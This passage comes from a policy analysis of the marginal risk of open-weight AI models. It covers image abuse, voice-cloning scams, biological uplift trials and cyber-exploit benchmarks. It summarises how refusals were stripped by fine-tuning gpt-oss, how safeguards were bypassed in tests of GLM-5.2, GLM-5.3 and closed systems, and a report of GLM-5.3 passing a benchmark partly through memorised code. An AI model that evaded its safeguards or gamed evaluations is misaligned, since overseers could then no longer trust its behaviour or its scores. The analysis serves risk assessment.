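The number of people who can use the open model tends to grow, though the example treats it as fixed. Hobbyists write simpler software, computers improve, and businesses put the model behind a website. As n_o approaches n_c, even mediocre filters make the closed service safer than the open model. The service can also improve its filters after a scandal, as xAI eventually tried to do, while the published weights stay as they are.

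For casual abuse by large numbers of people, the operator's safeguards and the ease of use seem to matter most. Openness probably matters more for the most extreme material and for how long the harm lasts. This is a judgement from uneven evidence, since none of the counts compares an open generator with a closed one that is equally easy to use. The Grok case shows that "closed" is too vague a standard for judging an open release. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work, and for image generators that assumption can reverse the conclusion about whether an open or a closed release is more dangerous.

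### Voice cloning

A scammer who copies someone's voice still has to deceive a listener and get money out of the bank. The victim may hang up and call the real person, or the bank may stop the payment. The chance of success is therefore well below 1, and there are more opportunities to prevent the harm than with an intimate picture.

Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) points out that the "granny scam", in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, is older than voice cloning. Rahul Sood of Pindrop told Axios that the pace of the scams and the believability of the voices had fundamentally changed. Pindrop sells fraud-detection tools, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, though the change he describes is plausible.

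Closed voice cloners offered little protection in 2025. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with products from six companies for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked customers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript, which required a recorded statement of consent, and Resemble AI had somewhat better protection, but neither company's safeguards were reliable.

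Consumer Reports added in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that many of the services did not collect identifying information from customers who made clones. Without this information, a closed service loses one of its main advantages, which is that the company can help the police find an offender even if its filters miss the crime.

The test measured what these products allowed rather than how often criminals used them, and the companies may have changed their safeguards since. But in July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general alleging that Speechify still had virtually no meaningful safeguards. Its announcement cites the commission's figure of $3.5 billion in reported losses to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times the amount in 2020.

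That $3.5 billion covers impersonation scams whether or not the scammer used AI. It doesn't separate cloned voices from human impostors, or open voice cloners from closed ones. Bengio and colleagues found that such misuse of AI is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited. These sources don't show what share of voice fraud depends on open models, so they don't support the claim that open voice cloners do more harm than closed ones.

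The marginal risk of an open voice cloner depends partly on how well closed services prevent misuse. A scammer who can clone a voice on a cheap website by ticking a box to claim consent gains little from downloading an open model, apart from greater privacy. If all the closed companies checked identities and verified consent, he would gain much more, and the open model's marginal risk would rise. Better safeguards on closed services would still be worthwhile, because some scammers would not bother to switch to an open model. But others would switch, so the safeguards would not prevent all the fraud now committed with closed services.

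### How often the harm occurs and how far it reaches

Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 percent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake that depicted somebody associated with their school. In Britain, children can use a service called Report Remove to help take down sexual images of themselves. They made 420 reports about images they believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and many children who find a fake sexual image of themselves presumably tell no one.

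The harm to the person depicted can be severe and lasting. Offenders can train a model on photographs of real abuse and then generate scenes that never happened, so a survivor may face new pictures of herself many years after the abuse ended. Even when a platform removes one picture, anyone who has the customised model can make another.

A fake picture or fraudulent call, however, usually harms only one person, family or firm. It can't spread from victim to victim like a virus, or disable a hospital and a power station at the same time. Even Grok's eleven days consisted of a huge number of separate incidents. The total harm can still be very large, because a popular generator may contribute to incidents every day for years.

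Such harm should be easier to measure than a rare catastrophe. The kind of pandemic that dominates Greenblatt's estimate might occur once in centuries, so a government could watch for decades without seeing one. If a country expects 10,000 separate incidents of image abuse a year, chance alone would typically move the total by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), or 1 percent. A 10 percent rise after a major release would stand out if someone counted incidents the same way each year and recorded which model made the pictures.

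## Biological risk from specialised models and from language models

Officials can measure the harm from fake pictures by counting them, but they can't wait for pandemics to measure biological risk. Researchers instead test whether general language models and biological design models help with parts of an attacker's work. A language model can teach someone biology and give advice in the laboratory. A design model proposes new sequences, which have no effect until someone physically makes them.

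### More attackers or worse attacks

Sandbrink (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models would mainly let more people attempt harms that are already possible, while design models would mainly increase the worst harm that experts could cause.

Small groups that tried to make biological weapons often failed because they didn't know enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed even though it had a virologist with a doctorate, in one case probably because it lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions leave out. Sandbrink thought a chatbot might supply some of this knowledge by answering questions about a particular laboratory and a particular failure, though he wasn't sure words alone would be enough. He also expected chatbots to make biological weapons look easier to produce than they are, which would encourage more attempts.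 Al-Qaeda, for example, began to pursue such weapons seriously only after American officials had talked publicly about the danger.

Design models would mostly help states and well-equipped groups. Evolution may limit how dangerous a natural pathogen becomes, and Sandbrink feared that design models could eventually help people create pathogens that exceed that limit. The models might also make biological weapons predictable enough to interest armies, which have generally found them too unreliable to use. He considered the worst kind of terrorist attack improbable, because few people want to cause one and designing the weapon would take repeated rounds of building and testing.

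Because expected harm is the product of attempts, success rate and damage, the two kinds of model are more dangerous together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected harm from biological attacks is H a year. A language model triples the number of successful attacks, and a design model makes each success ten times as damaging. Alone, the language model adds 2H and the design model adds 9H, a total of 11H. But if the same attackers can use both, the expected harm becomes

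$$3 \times 10 \times H = 30H$$

and the two models have added 29H. An analyst who measured each release separately and summed the results would miss about 60 percent of the added harm. Sandbrink thought such a combination plausible, because language models could help people operate design tools that they wouldn't otherwise understand.

In biology, it would be a mistake to restrict only general models and let developers publish narrow ones freely. Most people who download a biological design model can do no harm with it, but the few who can are also the people most able to cause a catastrophe. The 2023 US executive order on AI took account of this risk by setting a much lower reporting threshold for biological models than for general ones.

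Yet restricting release may work better for language models than for design tools, even though design tools have the more frightening worst case. Sandbrink pointed out that only a few wealthy companies could train the best language models, and that opportunists without much skill would struggle to get round a restriction. Experts may already use design tools in legitimate jobs, or have the skill to get round a restriction. Companies and university groups had also made all the leading protein-design tools he named open source. He therefore wanted developers to offer powerful language models only through a controlled service. For design tools he put more weight on monitoring, law enforcement and checks by companies that make DNA to order, although he thought controlled access worth exploring for the riskiest ones.

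In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead observed that experts had focused on whether chatbots could help novices start a pandemic. He thought some biological tools might pose greater risks by advancing the scientific frontier, and that these tools would probably need their own policy.

In 2023 the case for worrying about either kind of model relied more on history than on measurement. Sandbrink cited an exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to gather alarming information within an hour, but noted that no comparison group had tried the same task with a search engine. He didn't want governments to wait for better evidence on language models, because a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it openly. A year later, with similarly limited evidence, Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to fund research before restricting anything.

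### What specialised models have produced

In 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues tested what a drug-discovery model would generate if used to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. Within hours it had generated about 40,000, none of which the researchers made. A chemist with the list would still have had to work out how to make a molecule, obtain the ingredients and handle the product safely, and some of the predictions might have been wrong. Sandbrink, who cites the study, expected AI to change chemical weapons less than biological ones, because a poison doesn't spread from person to person.

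In 2025 a team at the Arc Institute used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Igiogbe (2026) reports in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* that the team started from a well-studied virus that can't infect people, built the most promising designs and put them into bacteria, where new virus particles multiplied.

A working genome is much stronger evidence of ability than a list of predicted poisons, but producing it depended on laboratory specialists who chose among the designs, made the DNA and tested it in living cells. Someone who had only downloaded the model would have had written designs but no working genome.

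In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026), who has some academic background in bacteriophages, doubts that the designs were very new. The team had fine-tuned the model on thousands of genomes and then prompted it with the start of a known one. eukaryote compares this to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line, and then admiring its gift for poetry. On this view, the experiment shows that a model can vary a known virus and keep it working, which is far less than designing a virus with chosen properties. eukaryote still wants researchers to stop this kind of work before it reaches that point.

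This criticism weakens the claim that design models have already increased the maximum harm possible, but it leaves open what a skilled laboratory could do next. Fine-tuning was part of the method, and because Evo 2's weights are public, other laboratories can fine-tune it on their own data without asking the developer.

### Attack plans written in 2024

The 2024 studies of language models tested planning rather than laboratory work. RAND asked 36 people in small teams to act as attackers and write plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower on average than the internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used ordinary public versions of the models, and refusals hindered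 them.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. To avoid refusals, OpenAI gave the biologists a research version with fewer restrictions. Judges marked the answers for accuracy and completeness on a ten-point scale. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant.

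If the pattern in OpenAI's results was real, people who already knew a lot of biology gained more from GPT-4 than people who knew a little. That would be some evidence against the idea that language models are dangerous mainly when novices use them. But the differences were small and uncertain, and GPT-4 is far weaker than the models people can download today.

### Novices at the computer

Later studies found much larger gains on written and computer-based tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute asked people without expert training to write laboratory instructions for work with viruses. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with those who had only the internet. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean a success rate of about 34 percent for the group using models,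 not 47 percent.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten participants from outside science answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems that took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models, mostly leading models from mid-2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the eight sets also had results from experts working without AI, and novices with language models outperformed those experts on three.

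The models often performed even better on their own, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that novices weren't making full use of them. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

*Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, points out that the scores behind the multiple were low, with accuracy rising from about 5 percent to about 17 percent. That is about a 3.4-fold increase, smaller than the published multiple, which probably comes from a statistical model rather than the raw scores. At 17 percent, a novice still gets about five questions in six wrong, far from expert performance. Even with low scores on hard tests, the gain matters because an attacker can try more than once and can ask several models the same question.

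Agents can now do some of this work themselves, without relying on a novice to do it. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming, leading models matched or beat human experts. In one laboratory test, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. Sandbrink had expected robots to reduce the need for laboratory skills in the longer term. One success at a routine task doesn't show that they have, and an attacker would also need access to the robot.

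### Novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work, according to a researcher who set out to test this (METR, 2026). The few existing laboratory studies were tiny. One at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten participants.

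*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, each person worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers taught them safety but not technique. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

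The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was a little wider, and significant, among participants who attended nearly every session. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

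So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The organisers had expected nearly 19 percent of the internet group to complete the central tasks, but only 6.6 percent did. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The results are therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large benefit, but poor evidence against a modest one.

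The trial is also relevant to open release, even though every model in it was closed. The organisers had arranged for the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, to be turned off, so the participants were in roughly the same position as someone with an open-weight model of the same ability.

### Why good answers didn't lead to good laboratory work

Specialists write most biology tests, so the questions already contain the right terms and the relevant facts. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which facts matter or notice when a model's answer is wrong. The novice's evidence is also messier than the material in these tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, warns that tests built from charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results.

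Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Forty percent of the participants who had language models never uploaded a picture to them. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have been useful.

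A long job also gives a novice many chances to fail. If the steps have success rates s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₖ, the chance of finishing is

$$P = s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_k$$

If a model makes four out of five steps certain to succeed, the chance of completing the whole job still can't exceed the chance of completing the fifth step. Someone can therefore do far better on written questions and no better at the whole job. For the same reason, removing the worst obstacle could suddenly make a large difference.

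Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, cast doubt on a common interpretation of the trial, which is that the biggest obstacle was manual skill, something a chatbot can't easily supply. With others at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, they reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a task in which participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then carry out the practical work.

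Of the 60 people with models who got as far as requesting materials, 12 finished the task. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials, and another four used the right ones with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41 percent). The practical work seemed harder in the original records, with nearly four out of five people failing at it, because 56 people were recorded as having requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had requested wrong ones as well.

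If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who recognised bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the models' mistakes, rather than the participants' lab skills, caused a good part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

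The AI Security Institute also reports more worrying results from its internal studies, in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. In its summary, the institute doesn't say how many novices would have succeeded without a model, and those who consulted it more may simply have been more determined. The institute's results don't overturn the large trial's findings, but they are a reason to repeat the trial with newer models.

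### Who the attacker is

Hong's trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone acting in secret would have to arrange all of that alone. In other ways the trial was harder, because participants couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks.

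It also tested novices, who may not be the people to worry about most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on uplift mixed and suggests that the benefit may depend on what the user already knows. An expert in a neighbouring field, for instance, could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. They can recognise a bad answer and already have some manual skill, so fewer steps would hold them back. The larger laboratory trials needed to test this would be difficult to run, because experts are much rarer than undergraduates and their time is expensive.

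*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the imagined attacker before they begin testing. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This is particularly useful for open releases, because a developer can't respond after release to an attacker it hadn't considered. It would also stop people from treating a trial with inexperienced students as evidence of what a state laboratory could do.

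### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI considered what an attacker could do by retraining the model. Other developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is a poor measure of what people can do with a model after fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, without releasing the result.

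The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build a similar model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. Then they trained it further on biology, using specialist data and a web browser. They gave it extra practice in finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, because it had fallen furthest behind human experts on that task in early tests.

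The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with a form of o3, then a leading closed model, that didn't refuse requests. This form of o3 represented what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. Despite its extra training, the altered gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in instructions.

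OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached that level either, even after the hostile training.

The company also compared the altered model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to see whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best, though often by little. It was about equal to Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on another, and clearly ahead of its rivals on a troubleshooting test. In the SecureBio tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

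This comparison was uneven because OpenAI hadn't given the other open models any hostile training. An attacker could have improved them too, so the study probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. On most tests, the ordinary version of another open model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary version of gpt-oss without a browser. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights that August.

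The method is clearly better than testing a model with its refusals intact. Someone with the skill and money to fine-tune gpt-oss can share the altered version with people who have neither. A developer therefore needs to know what the best-equipped attacker could make, even if it worries mainly about novices.

But the tests were written, and nobody used the altered model in a laboratory. Hong's trial gives a rough idea of what might have happened if someone had. Its participants could use o3 and several other strong models, and they completed the central tasks no more often than people with only the internet. The altered gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, so a novice using it would probably have done much the same. Neither study shows how much such models would help an experienced biologist.

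### Open-weight language models in 2026

The AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap held for biology, open-weight models would have caught up with the closed models in Hong's trial by about April 2026. The best open-weight models have improved since then, so a novice who downloads one today can probably get better laboratory advice than the trial's participants did.

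Developers have begun to publish their own assessments of such models. In November 2026 Reflection AI introduced Beam, an open-weight language model with about 501 billion weights. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's biological risk as "Limited", the same rating it gives for chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The company uses a marginal-risk framework, meant to ensure that the release adds no risk beyond what already exists.

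The "Limited" rating therefore means only that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. If those models were already dangerous, Beam could be just as dangerous and still earn the rating. OpenAI had also assessed whether gpt-oss crossed a fixed level of danger, which didn't depend on what other companies had released.

However, it is becoming harder to test whether a model has reached the fixed level. In February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods. A developer that openly releases a model at the same level will have the same uncertainty and will be unable to withdraw the model if it guesses wrong.

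As with voice cloning, better safeguards on closed models raise the risk that an open release adds. In 2025 most of the novices in Zhang's study could get sensitive biological information from closed models without much trouble, so an equally able open model would have given them little extra. But developers of closed models have been improving their safeguards. Experts at the AI Security Institute got round the biological safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart, taking 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. A novice would probably need far longer.

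## Cyberattacks and open general language models

A cyberattack takes place mostly on computers, so an AI agent that can write and run programs may carry out much of the attack. Someone who gets advice from a language model about making a biological virus still has to do the laboratory work. Higher test scores should therefore lead to harm sooner in cybersecurity than in biology, unless defenders improve as quickly.

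In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open language models added little risk of attacks on software flaws. The open model they tried was Llama 2. By the summer of 2026, open-weight models could complete a third to half of a simulated attack on a company without human help, and by the autumn there were real attacks to compare with the test results.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The researchers matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the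 two releases.

One test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding software flaws or solving a cryptography problem. The researchers sorted the tasks by how much experience a person would need. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited a specialist with one to three years' experience, 19 a specialist with three to ten years, and 8 a specialist with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

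AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. Its experts built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called "The Last Ones", and divided the attack on it into 32 steps. They estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them all. Each model started with access to the network and made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released slightly less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models even when it was new.

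AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. On these figures, defenders lost two or three months of that time in about a year.

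Even a short lag can leave open models far less capable if closed models have just improved quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came out in June but matched models from February and earlier, so it had not reached the level of the April models. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether later open-weight models would reach it.

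AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because the test uses only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls partway, the result also doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of the longer task. The networks have no staff defending them, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, as a criminal group with time and money could, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

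### What an attempt costs

The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the network test cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models on other companies' computers, so real costs may differ.

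For an attacker who can keep trying, the cost of a success matters more than the cost of an attempt. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

A model that costs $1.19 a run and succeeds 1.4 percent of the time costs about the same per success as one that costs $85 a run and always succeeds. A low price doesn't help against a target that the model can't break into at all, and in a defended network each failure may alert someone. But it helps an attacker who tries thousands of badly protected targets and needs to break into only a few.

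### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of four months behind the best closed models. Its overall capabilities were level with those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, which implies a longer lag of six months.

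CAISI's results also show how large a difference in ability those four months represented. One of its tests was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that gives a model 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome web browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. CAISI had switched off the safeguards in the service around the closed models, so ordinary customers could not have got as much from them.

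GLM-5.2 did have some safeguards. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits, without stating such a purpose, it never refused. CAISI regards these results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model, since anyone running their own copy can remove the refusals.

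The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI in July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, against 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

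Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. One success is too few to establish its true success rate, which could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. If the rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

An unreliable model can therefore seriously threaten a small firm that doesn't monitor its network, but it is much less dangerous to a company that notices the first failed attempt. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone instructed it to and gave it initial access.

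Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on general ability but had a low exploit score. As an explanation, The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's closed models, a practice called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Kimi K3 would have had few such answers to learn from. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but also with Moonshot having given the model little training in building exploits. If The Decoder is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones, at least until an open developer trains those skills directly.

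### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, trained GLM-5.3 directly on software and security tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company made the model solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing its size or design. The model attempted the tasks in simulated workspaces and earned rewards for succeeding. In Z.ai's own tests, its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, a bigger increase than the company had aimed for.

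The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another organisation with enough computing power, skill and practice tasks could have trained them in the same way without telling anyone. An assessment of GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it therefore missed more than half of the exploit-building ability that further training could bring out. Few criminals could match Z.ai's training effort, but a state probably could.

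On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company planned to test and strengthen its safeguards during the delay and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

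According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in source code, it scored 84.5 percent, just above the 83.8 percent of Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 was well ahead, with 78 percent. The reporters Baptista and Chen also describe a timed test of attack development, in which GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks when given two hours and 130 when given six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. The extra time raised GLM-5.3's total by 24 percent and Mythos 5's by 36 percent.

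The CyberGym score may also overstate GLM-5.3's skill. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model remembered from training had contributed to the answer. Remembering the original code makes a planted flaw easier to spot, but it would help less in finding a flaw that had always been there. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so GLM-5.3's lead over them may still be real.

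Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with the time since closed models had gained similar abilities. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so defenders outside its programme had waited about four and a half months, of which Z.ai's pause made up about a tenth. Z.ai also said it had added filters for dangerous requests, oversight of the model while it works, and training to refuse harmful tasks. Of these, only the refusal training is built into the weights. Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme, but it acknowledged that it could not control how people altered or used the model once the weights were public.

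The delay did not cover the whole GLM-5.3 family either. While the main model's weights were still private, Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights. A pause before publishing can also serve a commercial purpose. In a podcast that accompanies *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Florian Brand observes that developers increasingly keep a new open model to themselves for a few weeks, during which no other company sells access to it.

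On 17 August, before Z.ai's pause had ended, Greg Brockman, president of its rival OpenAI, responded by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably make the threat grow significantly faster. Z.ai published the main model's weights around the end of August. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the release under that month.

### Anthropic's analysis and other tests

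On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits without human help, much as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the count as 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The success rates are 12.2 and 13.7 percent, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

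$$\sqrt{\frac{0.122 \times 0.878}{410} + \frac{0.137 \times 0.863}{410}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points. The test therefore doesn't show that either model was better.

Fasano and colleagues also reported that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that Z.ai had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

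Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that a cheaper open rival is dangerous. But its finding about exploits is easy to believe because it agrees with Z.ai's own figures, as the ExploitBench scores show.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score (percent) | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4 | AISI and CAISI, in The Decoder |
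| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2 | AISI and CAISI, in The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | Z.ai, in DeepLearning.AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0 | Z.ai, in DeepLearning.AI |

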